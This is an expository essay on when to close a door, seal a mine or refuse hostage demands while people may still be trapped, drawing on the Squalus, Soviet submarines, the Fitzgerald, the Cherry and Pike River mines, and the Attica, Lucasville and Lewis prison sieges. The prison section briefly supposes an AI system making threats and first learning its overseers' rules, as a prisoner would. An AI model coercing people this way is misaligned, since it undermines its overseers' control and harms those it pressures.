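The *Squalus* was on a practice dive off New Hampshire on May 23, 1939. It carried 56 crew members and three civilians, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard helps rescue U.S. submarine Squalus over 80 years ago* (2023). On the surface, its diesel engines drew air through large pipes that a valve had to close before the submarine went under. In *Statement of USS Squalus Survivor, I*, the diving officer, Lieutenant Doyle, recalled that the indicator lights showed every opening closed.

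Harold Preble, a civilian naval architect, timed the dive to 50 feet at 58 seconds. Moments later, someone telephoned from aft that the engine room was flooding. Doyle ordered the ballast tanks blown. At 80 feet the submarine seemed to stop sinking, but then its stern dropped and it slid to the bottom.

Maness's job was to stand by the door at the back of the control room and close it in an emergency. Behind it were the after battery room, two engine rooms and the after torpedo room. *Chamber Filled With Water*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that week archived on Papers Past, carried his account under a misspelled name. He had partly closed the door when five shipmates cried out, so he held it open until they were through and then shut it. All 26 people still behind the door died, while the 33 forward of it survived.

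Two naval records suggest that he shut it late. In *Statement of USS Squalus Survivor, II*, Preble (1939) said that water from a ventilation pipe knocked him down, and that he then saw "them" close the door with water already flowing through it. The Navy's salvage history, reproduced in ibiblio's *Salvage of USS Squalus*, estimates that 50 tons of water had entered the control room by then, some of it through the ventilation pipes rather than the door. The submarine was at roughly 60 feet when the call came. At that depth, a one-square-foot opening admits 50 tons in about 25 seconds, so he may not have waited long.

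If Maness had shut the door at once, he would have saved 28 people. Waiting could save 33, but the water might have stopped him from closing the door at all, and then everyone would probably have died. Leaving aside any chance of survival behind the door, waiting saved lives on average if the risk of losing the control room was below 5 in 33, or about 15%. Once 33 people were safe, waiting for one more man was worth it only if the added risk was below 1 in 34, or about 3%. Meanwhile, the rising water was increasing the actual risk.

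According to *USS Squalus (SS-192)*, an account by the Universal Ship Cancellation Society, which collects naval postmarks, Maness probably should have shut the door immediately, and nobody would have faulted him if he had. If that is right, he delayed for a few seconds before following the rule. Five men survived because of that delay, and the other 28 survivors would have died if he had waited much longer.

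### What Maness did and what he knew

Later writers disagree about how many men got through. A 1988 article by the historian Carl LaVO, quoted in the Lane Memorial Library's *Routine test dive turned into tragedy*, also gives five. Niderost, in a military-history magazine, gives seven, and the military magazine Coffee or Die gives eight. Neither Preble nor Doyle gives a number, and Doyle does not mention the door. Five is the best-supported figure, because it comes from the man who was holding the door and appeared in print within days.

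The version with eight men has another problem. In it, Maness held the door until he was too tired to keep it from slamming shut. But the stern was lower than the bow, so the door's own weight would have pulled it open. Judson Bland, a survivor whom the United Press reporter McLemore (1939) interviewed, put the submarine's tilt at about 45 degrees and said that closing the door took "super-strength". This matters because if Maness's strength had given out, he would not have decided to shut the door on the people behind it.

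Niderost and Coffee or Die also say that the captain, Oliver Naquin, gave Maness the task during the emergency. Doyle and Preble both recorded the orders to blow the tanks but no order about the door, so Maness more likely acted on his standing duty. Preble's "them" suggests that someone may have helped Maness, although Bland credited one sailor.

Maness said he realized that men must be trapped aft, but that there was "no time for sentiment". He explained that the crew trained rigidly to act, and that he gave his shipmates' fate no more thought than he would have expected from them in his place. His reasoning is close to the argument from equal risk in the first section, and he had just acted on it.

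The quotation from Maness may not be reliable. McLemore noted that senior naval officers stood close by during Bland's interview, ready to stop him if he said anything controversial, and that Bland sounded almost rehearsed. Maness may have spoken under similar supervision. His claim that he gave no thought to the others also fits poorly with the fact that he held the door for five of them.

Maness knew the men behind the door. *Tragic Tale Of Doomed Seaman's Fiancee Retold* (Heilshorn, 2000) reports that one of them, a torpedoman named Sherman Shirley, was due to marry five days later with Maness as his best man. Maness could not have known whether Shirley or anyone else farther aft was still alive, a problem that mine managers also face when they seal a fire.

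### The search behind the door

Some of the men behind the closed door might still have been saved. The after torpedo room was the compartment farthest from the leak, and if the men there had shut their own door in time, they could have waited for rescue as the men forward did.

After the submarine *S-4* sank with all hands in 1927, public anger over deaths that the Navy might have prevented pushed it to develop a rescue chamber, a steel bell that could lock onto a submarine's hatch. American submarines had a suitable hatch at each end (Momsen, 1939, *Rescue and Salvage of USS Squalus*). On May 24 and early on May 25, the chamber brought up all 33 survivors from the *Squalus* in four trips.

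By then there was little hope for anyone aft. One survivor quoted in Papers Past said the crew had tried for hours to reach the after compartments by telephone, and Doyle never heard any sound from there. But the officers were not certain that the after torpedo room had flooded, so Rear Admiral Cyrus Cole decided on one last trip to check. In his account, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Report of Rescue Operations* (1939), Cole acknowledges that the rescue "might reasonably have been considered complete" before that trip.

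Two divers, William Badders and John Mihalowski, rode the chamber down to the after hatch. They had to raise the air pressure inside it to match the sea, and if they had passed out, nobody could have entered the chamber to help them. When they eased the hatch open, water came in. Cole thought the two men had accepted the greatest personal risk of the operation.

The trip may have been reasonable. Suppose it had a 5% chance of killing both divers, an average loss of 0.1 lives, and that ten men could have been in the torpedo room. Then it was worth making if there was more than a 1% chance that those ten were alive and the chamber could save them. Two days of silence made survival unlikely, but the chance may still have been above 1%.

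A better design might have spared Maness the decision. Papers Past's *Squalus Disaster* reported that Naquin, at the naval inquiry in June, recalled a recommendation made 19 years earlier, after another submarine sank. The recommendation was for a device to keep the ballast tanks from flooding until the engines' air valves had closed. He thought such a device might have saved the *Squalus*.

### Sealed compartments in Soviet submarines

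Soviet submarine crews worked under a stricter rule. In an emergency, the men in each compartment sealed it and fought the fire or flood where they were. They needed permission from the command post to leave a damaged compartment, and men in neighboring compartments needed it to open the door to them. The captain could still order an evacuation, but the man at the door could not decide for himself whether to let people through, as the man at the door on the *Squalus* had.

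A captain who is not standing at the door may find it easier to refuse, and may know the state of the whole boat. But the captain may also be slow to learn that a compartment is beyond saving, and the men inside have to wait for an answer.

A fire aboard the nuclear submarine *K-3*, in which 39 men died, shows the danger of opening a door to check on the people behind it. The submarine's hydraulic system caught fire in the Norwegian Sea on September 8, 1967. Automatic extinguishers released carbon dioxide, which killed the men in the first and second compartments. Men in the third compartment opened the door to the second to find out what had happened to the people there. The gas spread, and more men lost consciousness. The crew then sealed off the forward compartments, surfaced, and reached port four days later.

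It is unclear whether opening the door broke the rule. The command post was in the third compartment, so the men at the door were probably acting with the captain's knowledge. The first investigators judged that the crew had reacted promptly and correctly, and recommended many of them for awards. A later commission from Moscow found a cigarette lighter in the torpedo compartment and considered the position of one body suspicious. It blamed the fire on a sailor's smoking and barred any awards. We can't tell from either verdict how many men, if any, died because of the open door.

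On the submarine *K-19*, a closed compartment protected the men it trapped. On February 24, 1972, the submarine was 120 meters down in the North Atlantic when hydraulic fluid leaked onto a hot filter and started a fire. The submarine surfaced, and most of the survivors transferred to other ships, but twelve men were still in the torpedo room at the stern, behind the burned compartments. A gale delayed the tow, and conditions in the engine room kept rescuers from reaching the twelve. They spent more than three weeks in the torpedo room and came out alive. The fire killed 28 men on board, and two more died after being moved to rescue ships.

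If the twelve had opened their door early on, they would probably have let in the smoke and poisonous gas that were killing men elsewhere. In that case, s in the inequality from the first section was negative, because opening the barrier would have lowered the insiders' chance of survival. Keeping the door shut was then in the interest of the people on both sides. This is true only when the people inside are in a compartment free of the hazard. A man sealed in with the fire gains nothing from a closed door, and we can't tell how many of the 28 might have lived if they had been free to leave.

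### The *Losharik* fire of 2019

On July 1, 2019, a fire killed 14 Russian naval officers aboard a secret nuclear-powered submersible in the Barents Sea. News reports identified the vessel as the *Losharik*. Nearly everything known about the officers' last actions comes from the Russian government.

Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu told President Putin that the 14 had died of smoke inhalation (Kremlin.ru, *Meeting with Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu*, 2019). He said the next day that the sailors had first got a civilian from industry out, then closed a hatch behind him to keep the fire from spreading to the rest of the vessel, and then fought to save the vessel (Meduza, *Russian defense minister discusses survivors of July 1 submarine fire*, 2019). DW reported a Kremlin announcement that credited Captain Second Rank Dmitry Solovyev, who died, with saving the civilian and closing the hatch.

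If this is accurate, the officers made an exception for the one person aboard who was not in the navy, then shut themselves in with the fire. That would be the clearest case here of people closing a barrier on themselves. But we cannot judge it from the official statements, which leave out whether the other officers could also have left and whether any tried to. The Associated Press (2019) noted that the ministry had not disclosed how many people were aboard, and that reports of four or five surviving crew members were unconfirmed. Putin's spokesman called some of the details state secrets, and DW found that many observers doubted the government.

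No survivor has publicly confirmed or contradicted the story. An account of heroism also helped the government explain the deaths of 14 officers on a vessel it would not discuss. The *Losharik* is therefore much weaker evidence than the *Squalus*, where several survivors described the same few minutes and not all of their accounts went through the same official.

### Waiting at the exit on USS *Fitzgerald*

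The crew of a modern surface ship can wait slightly longer before sealing a flooding compartment. At about 1:30 a.m. on June 17, 2017, the container ship *ACX Crystal* struck the American destroyer *Fitzgerald*. According to the *Navy Report on USS Fitzgerald*, the hatches on the lower decks were shut, as the rules required at that hour. But the crew had left open the scuttles, smaller openings in the hatches that a person can climb through, so that people could move around the ship. This was normal practice, even though it reduced protection against flooding, and that night the open scuttles gave the crew a way out.

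Seawater flooded Berthing 2, a sleeping area with 35 sailors inside. Survivors later estimated that it nearly filled within 30 to 60 seconds, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. They lined up fairly calmly at the port-side ladder. By the time the third sailor reached it, the water was waist deep.

Two sailors stayed at the bottom of the ladder to help the others out. Stars and Stripes reported that they left only when the water was up to their necks. From the top they kept searching, reached into the dark water, and pulled out two people who were completely submerged.

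The last man they saved had been in the bathroom. Military Times' *Water on deck, get out* (2017) reports that the water pinned him between the lockers and the ceiling, but he pulled himself free and swam toward the open scuttle, "the only light he could see". He had breathed in water by the time the sailors reached him. The two noticed that water was also reaching the landing from Berthing 1 only after they had pulled him out. It is unclear when anyone closed the scuttle, or exactly how long the two had waited. By the survivors' estimates, the men at the foot of the ladder can't have stayed there for much more than a minute.

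Twenty-eight sailors got out, one of them by another exit, and seven died. Gary Rehm, one of the dead, had pushed a shipmate out from under a falling locker. WGBH's *A hero's story from the scramble to survive on the USS Fitzgerald* (2017) reports that he was presumed to have stayed to look for others. Divers found his body last, in a bathroom full of wreckage.

The Navy praised the two men at the ladder for doing what it expects of sailors in that situation, and Task & Purpose quotes its judgment that they "likely saved the lives of at least two of their shipmates". So the Navy expected them to keep the exit open while people could still use it, rather than shut it at the first sign of water. Waiting was less dangerous on the *Fitzgerald* than on the *Squalus*, because a large surface ship can usually stay afloat with one compartment flooded, whereas water in the control room of a sinking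 submarine threatens everyone.

### Why crews usually close the door

The person who closes a watertight door on a ship or submarine generally shares the danger with the people it protects. If Maness had waited too long, he would have drowned too. An official who writes a rule for an Ebola ward can be wrong without getting sick, and even the managers of the Apollo quarantine, who shared the danger in theory, thought it was unlikely to harm them.

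Shared danger makes it easier to keep a door closed, but it may also tempt a frightened sailor to shut it too early. A closed door is therefore not good evidence that a rule overcame sympathy for the people inside, since sailors may have closed it out of fear. Maness and the two sailors on the *Fitzgerald* all waited while the water rose around them, which suggests that fear did not decide everything.

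Sailors in a flooding passage also have no doubt that water is coming in, and any delay endangers everyone almost immediately. On a submarine, p can rise from a few percent to near certainty within a minute, which leaves the people inside no time to argue and the closer little time to invent reasons for delay.

Maness attributed his actions to training. Preble saw its effects and wrote that the officers and men behaved as if the same emergency arose on every dive. Practice can make closing a door a habit, so that whoever designed the drill has mostly made the decision already. This is a weak form of precommitment, because a trained man can still hesitate, as Maness did.

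The *Fitzgerald* case limits how much training can explain about a crew's behavior. An internal Navy investigation, quoted in Navy Times' *A watery hell* (2019), found that nearly all the sailors assigned to Berthing 2, 36 of them, were overdue for escape training, which they were supposed to repeat every six months. They still lined up at the ladder. Either the earlier training had lasted, or people in a small crew who know each other will often behave well without much practice. Taking turns on a ladder is also easier to get right than closing a door on a friend.

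Maness's other reason was that he would have expected the same treatment himself. A crew that goes to sea knowing the rule has accepted it in a way that the residents of West Point never did. But a man who works in the engine room, like the stoker in the first section, is behind the same door on every dive, while Maness's post was forward of it. Two of the three civilians on the *Squalus* also died aft, and they were there to help prepare for trials, not as crew.

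This explanation is harder to apply to Soviet crews, because some of the men were conscripts. In July 1961, eleven years before its fire, *K-19* lost the coolant in one of its reactors. The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, ordered engineers to build a new cooling system in intense radiation. They succeeded, but eight of them died within three weeks. Zateyev also feared a mutiny, so he had nearly all the small arms thrown overboard and kept five pistols for his most trusted officers. He evidently did not think that having joined the navy would be enough to make everyone accept the danger.

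The pattern behind all these explanations may also be weaker than it looks. Survivors can praise a submariner who closes a door in time, but if he holds it open ten seconds too long and the boat sinks with everyone aboard, investigators may never learn why it was open. Known cases therefore overstate how often submariners close the door, by an amount nobody can calculate. People do fail to close doors, and ships have sunk because escaping sailors left them open, although most of those sailors were probably running for their lives rather than holding a door for a friend.

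### What happened to the man who closed it

Newspapers treated Maness as a hero. That June, the Jackson County Journal (1939), in his home state of North Carolina, added his name to the "long honor roll of American naval heroes". Shirley's fiancée, Ruth Desautel, whom reporters had been hounding, told a local paper that she felt no bitterness toward Maness and understood why he had sealed the door.

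The effect on Maness is harder to establish. Gerald McLees, another survivor of the *Squalus*, told Heilshorn in 2000 that Maness was hospitalized and did not serve on the submarine again after the Navy raised it and renamed it *Sailfish*. McLees also said that Maness never spoke of what he had done that day. McLees did not give the reason for the hospital stay. It may have been a breakdown caused by guilt, or it may have resulted from spending nearly two days in a freezing hull.

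McLees was recalling events from 61 years earlier, and he never heard from Maness after the hospital stay, so he can't have known much about Maness's later years. His memory of Maness's silence also conflicts with the statement newspapers printed in May 1939. Maness may have talked to reporters only while naval officers were arranging interviews. Or whoever passed on the confident words about sentiment may have partly shaped them.

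The Navy later assigned him to another submarine, the *Growler*. It sank in the Pacific on November 8, 1944, during its eleventh patrol, with everyone aboard.

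## Mine fires sealed with miners below

Maness had seconds to shut the door on the *Squalus* and no way to learn whether anyone farther aft was alive. The people in charge of a burning coal mine may have days to decide whether anyone below could still be alive, and they can seal the mine if they conclude that everyone is dead.

### What sealing does

A coal fire needs oxygen, so covering every opening gradually smothers it. Sealing can also prevent explosions. Coal gives off methane, which explodes when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the air, but in a sealed mine methane eventually rises past that range while oxygen runs out. An Illinois coal report from 1909, reproduced on the ILMINES Wiki, describes a mine where gases from a fire exploded about every two hours, making rescue impossible. The company sealed both shafts, covering the main one with steel rails, boards, sand and finally concrete.

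The same seal cuts off the air supply of anyone alive below and keeps rescuers out. It can also cause an explosion, because the methane concentration may pass through the explosive range while something is still burning. A witness quoted in *What happened at Pike River* (2012), the report of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, called the choice "damned if you do and damned if you don't".

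### The first sealing at Cherry

The mine at Cherry, Illinois, had one shaft for hoisting coal and men and another that carried air down and held the escape stairs. On November 13, 1909, 481 men were working there when a kerosene torch apparently set fire to a car of hay, according to the Illinois Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report on the Cherry Mine Disaster* (1910). The fire spread to the roof timbers. Someone reversed the ventilation fan, which drew flames up the escape shaft and wrecked the fan.

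In the Cherry Mine fire of 1909, volunteers went down the main shaft seven times to bring men up. All twelve volunteers on the last trip burned to death. At about 4 p.m., some two and a half hours after the fire began, the company covered the main shaft to smother the flames, according to *The Cherry Mine Disaster of 1909* (Aldrich, 1997).

The twelve deaths showed that nobody could get through the bottom of the shaft, but they showed much less about conditions at the far ends of the tunnels, where more than 250 men were missing. By 10 p.m., people keeping order at the mine were saying there was "absolutely no hope", according to newspaper reports collected in the United States Mine Rescue Association's *St. Paul No. 2 Mine Fire*. Experienced local miners also thought the heat must have killed the men, while A. J. Earling, president of the railroad that owned the mine, said some might be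 alive.

Many of the miners were still alive when the company covered the shaft. George Eddy, a mine examiner, had gone down to warn them, and bad air had trapped him with about twenty others. They built walls of dirt across two tunnels and stayed behind them with no food and almost no water. Another group made hand-turned fans out of boards to move the air. On one blade someone wrote "All alive 2 p.m., 14", presumably meaning November 14, 22 hours after the shaft was covered. A miner who later died wrote in a diary at 12:44 p.m. on Monday, nearly 45 hours after the covering, that he and his companions were getting weak.

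Relatives at the surface suspected as much. James Hanney, president of the local miners' union, testified that the company did not cover the escape shaft that afternoon, and he thought the townspeople would not have allowed it. He quoted the superintendent as saying "the people in town would kill me" if he gave the order. A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *American Colliery Disaster* (1909) reported that experts had ordered carbon dioxide pumped into the mine before resealing it, and that relatives "fought frantically" to stop them. The state inspector Thomas Hudson does not mention the gas in his day-by-day account, so the experts may never have used it.

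Luella Twining, who reported from Cherry for a socialist newspaper, watched two men shovel sand over the seal. We Never Forget's *Luella Twining Reports for Appeal to Reason* describes a woman calling out to ask why they didn't just hit the trapped men on the head. A young miner told the crowd that he and others would go down if someone opened the mine, and that it wasn't too hot for them.

He was probably wrong about the heat. On Monday, November 15, rescuers uncovered the main shaft and ran the repaired fan. The fresh air made the half-smothered fire blaze up, and they had to close both shafts again. Leaving the mine open might therefore have killed men by feeding the fire, and sealing it might have killed them by cutting off their air. Nobody can say how many of the 259 deaths the sealing caused, or whether it helped keep Eddy's group alive by slowing the fire.

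### The argument over going back

George Rice, chief mining engineer at the United States Geological Survey, thought men might have retreated to places the smoke had not reached before the fan failed. By his account, Earling put this view to a meeting of inspectors on Wednesday, November 17. Nearly all wanted to halt the rescue because "there had been enough men lost already in attempted rescue work". Rice argued against them, and men wearing breathing apparatus went down again that night.

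Aldrich takes this story from a private letter that Rice wrote in 1932, and the story flatters Rice. Hudson's official account records the meeting and its decision to send men down, but does not mention a majority for stopping. But Hudson was one of the inspectors, so he also had a reason to leave out an embarrassing argument.

If Rice reported the inspectors' reason correctly, it was a poor one. The meeting's decision could not save the twelve dead volunteers, so their deaths mattered to it only as evidence of how dangerous another attempt would be. Suppose a descent by two men had a 20% chance of killing both, an expected loss of 0.4 lives. With 250 men missing, the descent was worth making if it raised their average chance of survival by just 0.16 percentage points.

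The men who went down saw no fire at the bottom of the air shaft. Over the next three days, firemen fought their way into the mine through the main shaft. Most of the inspectors went home on Friday, and the last three left at 10:30 on Saturday morning. Shortly after noon, a party searching for bodies met four of Eddy's men, the strongest of the group, who had left their shelter to try one last time to reach the shaft. Rescuers brought out 21 men a week after the fire started, and one of them died the next day.

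The rescue raised false hopes. Newspapers reported that night that rescuers were talking through a barricade to 67 more survivors, and one headline announced 91 men rescued, but searchers found nobody else alive.

### The second sealing

Early on November 25, state officials, firefighters and company representatives met again. The fire was creeping toward the main shaft, and smoke had practically driven the searchers out. According to Hudson, it "seemed to be the unanimous opinion" that everyone below was dead. The group sealed both shafts with steel and concrete because they thought this gave them the best chance of recovering the bodies later.

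This time they had much better evidence. Searchers had taken about 100 bodies out of the southern workings, and a party in the lower seam had found only dead men. But nobody had searched the northeastern workings, where many men had been on the day of the fire. The inspectors' agreement was weak evidence, since by Rice's account they had also been nearly unanimous eight days earlier, when Eddy's group was still alive.

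The decision was still probably right. If ten searchers each had a 20% chance of dying in the shaft, continuing would have killed two of them on average. Even if there was a 1% chance that 60 men were alive and within reach in the northeast, searching would have saved an average of only 0.6 lives. Workers reopened the mine on February 1, 1910, and in March they found 61 bodies huddled together. The report does not record when those men died.

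### Pike River, 2010

At Pike River in New Zealand, officials were much slower to presume that the men were dead. The coal mine had one practical way out, a long entrance tunnel. The designated second exit was a ladder up a ventilation shaft, but men who tested it could not climb all the way up. On the afternoon of November 19, 2010, methane exploded underground. Two men walked out, and 29 remained inside.

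The police took charge that evening. Their headquarters in Wellington kept two decisions for itself, whether to send rescuers in and whether to seal the mine, although the officer responsible had no mining expertise. The Royal Commission traced what happened next:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 20 | Mines rescue staff conclude that there is only a remote possibility of survivors, and want to start looking into sealing at once |
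| Early November 21 | An incident meeting rejects sealing until there is "zero chance" of survival |
| Evening, November 21 | Mines rescue staff recommend a sealing plan, but labor department officers say nobody will approve sealing unless it is clear that no one is alive |
| November 23 | Experts brief police on a machine that fills a mine with inert gas |
| November 24 | The mine explodes a second time, and officials accept that nobody could have survived |
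| November 26 and 28 | Two more explosions |
| December 1 | The machine starts work |

The police agreed to start preparing to bring the machine from Australia, but they also said "we don't want it in the car park". Anyone who saw it there would have understood that officials were giving up on a rescue.

Meanwhile, mines rescue teams did not enter Pike River. Many people expected them to, partly because rescuers had entered other New Zealand mines soon after explosions and brought out bodies. But at the Raspadskaya mine in Siberia, a second explosion had killed 19 rescuers about four hours after the first. On November 24, gas samples from a new borehole at Pike River suggested that something was still burning, so the experts kept the teams out. Pike River exploded again shortly afterward.

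The commission found that all 29 men probably died in the first explosion, or soon after it from poisonous gas and lack of oxygen. A laser scan on November 24 left some doubt, because it showed an open lid on a box of emergency breathing sets that two workers remembered closing less than two hours before the explosion. The blast might have thrown the lid open, someone might have opened it before the blast, or a survivor might have opened it afterward. The commission could not tell which, but noted that nobody had called the control room from there.

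If the commission is right about when the men died, sealing the mine at once would have neither saved nor killed any of them. The "zero chance" rule was also more sensible than it sounds. As long as rescuers stayed out, a seal could protect only the people working near the openings, such as the men who took gas samples at the top of the ventilation shaft. Beyond that, it would mainly have protected the tunnels and the chance of recovering the bodies. A small chance of saving 29 men can reasonably outweigh that. The commission treated sealing as out of the question while anyone might be alive.

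It criticized officials for also putting off preparations to seal the mine. Those preparations would not have harmed anyone inside. The machine started running about seven days after the second explosion. If officials had started on the morning of November 20 and worked at the same pace, they would have had it running around November 27, in time to prevent only the last explosion. A simple seal might have been quicker, but it could have set off an explosion.

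### What the families heard

The families had to rely on officials who were themselves hoping for survivors. On November 20, Peter Whittall, who spoke for the company, told reporters it was "quite conceivable" that many men were waiting at the end of a compressed-air pipe. That weekend, a mine manager told one of the two survivors, who felt guilty, that the shock wave would have killed the men farther in. On November 24, Whittall began a family meeting by saying that gas levels had improved and rescuers had been preparing to enter. People cheered, and then he told them about the second explosion. The Royal Commission found that these briefings had raised false hopes, but it did not find that Whittall had been dishonest.

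Families at Pike River later objected to sealing the mine because they wanted to recover the bodies and feared losing evidence of what had happened, whereas relatives at Cherry had feared that a seal would kill the men. In 2021, 22 of the 29 Pike River families opposed a government plan to seal the mine permanently without exploring beyond the entrance tunnel, and nearly 6,000 people signed a petition supporting them, as the World Socialist Web Site (2021) reported.

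### How to judge whether anyone is alive

Silence is evidence of death only to the extent that survivors could have got out or made contact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is alive, and that a survivor would have an 80% chance of getting out or making contact within a day. After a day of silence, the chance that someone is alive falls to about 2%. If the survivor's chance of getting out or making contact were 5% instead, the chance that someone is alive would fall only to 9.5%. Pike River was closer to the first case, since two men had walked out and there was a working telephone near the tunnel before the explosion. Cherry was closer to the second, because Eddy's group was behind a wall deep in the mine.

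Officials also need to know how many people are missing. The Samuel Gompers Papers reproduce a company statement that 11 men believed lost at Cherry were later found working elsewhere in Illinois. At Pike River, workers didn't always hang up or remove their identification tags, and the company took about 16 hours to confirm that 29 men were inside.

The Royal Commission recommended that experts at the mine start estimating the chance of survival at the first reasonable opportunity, with doctors on call, and revise the estimate as information arrives. It set no numerical threshold for sealing. It wanted the person in charge to be at the mine and to understand underground coal mining, and proposed a list of approved people to choose from. At the time, the mine manager took this role in Queensland, while in New South Wales the mine's operator did, overseen by government inspectors.

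The police had proposed that nobody should seal a mine until a coroner confirmed that everyone inside was dead. The commission rejected this because the coroner would have to rely on the same experts. That is true, but a coroner has no financial stake in the coal and could make the experts put their reasons on record. However, the inspectors at Cherry didn't own the coal either, and by Rice's account most of them still wanted to stop too early. It may help more to involve someone like Rice who knows the mine, and make it their job to argue that people could be alive.

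The Cherry fire also led the new federal Bureau of Mines to begin advising trapped miners to build barricades and wait for rescuers rather than try to escape through poisonous gas. Aldrich credits this advice with saving five men at Briceville, Tennessee, in 1911 and 47 at Layland, West Virginia, in 1915. But miners who follow it may be unable to signal to the surface, so it works only if the people above keep looking for them.

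## Prison hostage rules and locked cockpit doors

Prisoners can find out a prison's hostage rules before deciding whether to take a guard hostage, so officials write the rules partly to influence that decision. Schwartz and Barry (2005), in *Guide to Preparing for and Responding to Prison Emergencies*, describe a 1993 riot at Lucasville, Ohio, in which prisoners took copies of the negotiation manual from an office within about two hours. Announcing a rule for sealing a mine, by contrast, does not change how a coal fire burns. An AI system that made threats might, like a prisoner, find out the rules first.

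### What the prison rules require

Oklahoma's policy, *Crisis Situations*, in force since September 2024, is typical. An employee who becomes a hostage "immediately loses all administrative authority", and colleagues must ignore the hostage's orders. Negotiators may not agree to escape, release, amnesty or an exchange of hostages, or to provide weapons, alcohol, illegal drugs or money. So if prisoners hold a knife to the warden's throat and the warden orders the gate opened, the officer at the gate must keep it shut.

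The Federal Bureau of Prisons has a similar rule, on the grounds that captive staff of any rank "are considered to be under duress". Under the rule, a captured warden is no more useful to hostage-takers than any other captured employee. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026.

Oklahoma's wardens must tell staff about this danger and give them a hostage handbook, but the policy doesn't require anyone to sign it. Under the Oregon Department of Corrections' *Post Orders* (2018), security staff reread the instructions for their post every month, including the hostage rules, and sign a log to show that they have understood them. Their signature doesn't show that they agree to the rules.

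Under the California Code of Regulations' *Association with Incarcerated Persons*, volunteers, contractors and others who work near prisoners acknowledge receipt of a form from the state prison department, CDCR, that sets out its "NO HOSTAGE" policy. A separate rule in the same code requires the department to inform staff, visitors and prisoners that it will not recognize hostages "for bargaining purposes". Visitors who are told this can decide not to enter, but prisoners cannot, even though other prisoners may take them hostage.

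Under these policies, officials still try to save hostages, but they can't use certain means, above all letting the captor go. In Oklahoma, the overriding concern is the protection of life and property, and trained negotiators begin work as soon as possible. Oregon's policy is stricter: "no demands of the hostage taker(s) will be honored". Read literally, that would stop staff from sending in food if the hostage taker demanded it.

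Some of the rules also allow exceptions. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *6-10/020.00 Hostages* states that no inmate will leave a jail by taking hostages, but it lets senior officers approve exceptions. Oklahoma's prison director can approve them in writing. A prisoner who knows this has a reason to keep pressing the demand until it reaches someone who can approve an exception, as a seller in Schelling's example would approach the third party who held the buyer's bet.

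### Attica, 1971

On September 9, 1971, prisoners seized 42 guards and civilian workers at Attica, a state prison in western New York. Nearly 1,300 prisoners gathered with them in one yard. The prisoners demanded better food and medical care, religious freedom, higher pay and less censorship. They also demanded amnesty for anything they had done during the uprising and, at first, passage to a "non-imperialist" country.

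Prison officials usually refused to bargain until hostages were free. Russell Oswald, the state's corrections commissioner, went into the yard to negotiate anyway and agreed to 28 demands, but not to criminal amnesty. On September 11, a guard named William Quinn died of injuries from the first day. Amnesty then became much more important to the prisoners, because anyone who had taken part might now face a murder charge. Governor Nelson Rockefeller said he had no power to grant amnesty and would not have granted it anyway. He also turned down requests to come to the prison.

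On September 13, state police and guards attacked with rifles and shotguns, killing 29 prisoners and 10 hostages. Officials told reporters that prisoners had cut the hostages' throats, but autopsies showed that the hostages had died of gunshot wounds. Prisoners had killed three other prisoners earlier, so the death toll, including Quinn, was 43.

Rockefeller could have refused amnesty without an attack by keeping the gate shut and waiting. The hostages had already survived four days in the yard. The refusal also didn't last, because in 1976 a later governor, Hugh Carey, pardoned seven of the prisoners and closed most of the remaining cases.

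After Attica and the killing of Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics, the New York police began training specialists to talk to hostage-takers and delay them. Other police forces copied this approach, and the negotiators in Oklahoma's policy are part of the same tradition.

### Lucasville, 1993

The Lucasville prison held Ohio's most violent prisoners. In April 1993, its warden planned to force Muslim prisoners to take a tuberculosis skin test that they said their religion forbade. Prisoners rioted on Easter Sunday, the day before testing was due to begin, and took 11 officers hostage.

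Some of those officers had been in a stairwell designed as a refuge. Each housing block had one at the back, where officers could lock themselves in and telephone for rescue. They carried no key to the outer door, because prisoners who overpowered them could have used it to get into the yard. Two officers locked themselves in and called the control center four times, but nobody came. On the fifth call, a different person answered and immediately took an armed team to the stairwell. The prisoners broke through the wall just as the team arrived, an hour after the first call.

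No rule required staff to leave the two officers there. The shift commander and the other lieutenant had been injured in the first minutes, and nobody else took charge. Schwartz and Barry found that the emergency plans were outdated and partly contradictory, and that staff didn't know them.

The prisoners demanded single cells, more education and visits, and an end to forced racial integration of cells. On the fourth day, they hung out a sheet threatening to kill a hostage. A prison spokeswoman told reporters that prisoners had made such threats from the beginning, and that there was no reason to take this one more seriously. The prisoners were following the news on radio and television. The next day they killed Robert Vallandingham, an officer whom both staff and prisoners liked.

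Most staff blamed the spokeswoman's remark for Vallandingham's death. The prisoners might have killed him anyway, but the remark gave them a reason to prove that their threat was serious. A public policy of ignoring threats carries the same risk.

Officers who had just passed Vallandingham's body begged the warden to order an assault. He refused, because three groups of prisoners were holding the remaining hostages in different places and an assault would probably have killed them. Officials traded a live radio broadcast for one hostage and a live television broadcast for another. They also sent in food, and eventually accepted a list of 21 grievances and promised to review them. The last five hostages walked out on the eleventh day.

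Vallandingham was the only hostage who died. The other nine dead were prisoners killed by fellow prisoners. Nobody got amnesty, and the state later won 48 of its 50 court cases over the riot.

### Lewis, 2004

Arizona had a simpler rule against negotiating with hostage-takers at all. On January 18, 2004, two prisoners at the Lewis prison, Ricky Wassenaar and Steven Coy, tried to escape and ended up holding two officers hostage in an armed watchtower. The officers were Jason Auch and a woman the official report calls Doe. Wassenaar demanded a helicopter and a pizza. He also offered to trade Auch, who had a head injury, for a sergeant or a lieutenant, but the captain on the telephone refused.

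The authorities then negotiated for 15 days. A police robot delivered a radio, cigarettes and cheeseburgers, and the prisoners handed over ammunition, drugs and pepper spray. After a week, negotiators agreed to send half of a large food order before the prisoners released Auch and the other half afterward. On the last day they delivered steaks, baked potatoes and beer, along with paperwork for the prisoners' transfer out of Arizona's prison system. Doe came out that evening and the two men surrendered.

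Nobody died, but deaths are an incomplete measure of the harm. Coy sexually assaulted Doe soon after entering the tower, and she was held hostage for a week longer than Auch.

Snipers also had orders to shoot if both men appeared on the roof and they had a clear shot, but police commanders said the chance never came. The tower was the most secure structure in the unit, so it protected the two prisoners. The governor's review panel concluded that negotiation had been "a practical necessity" and advised Arizona to abolish its no-negotiation policy. The Arizona Capitol Times (2004) reported that Governor Janet Napolitano appointed Thomas Zlaket, a retired state supreme court justice, to lead a separate inquiry into how officials had handled the talks.

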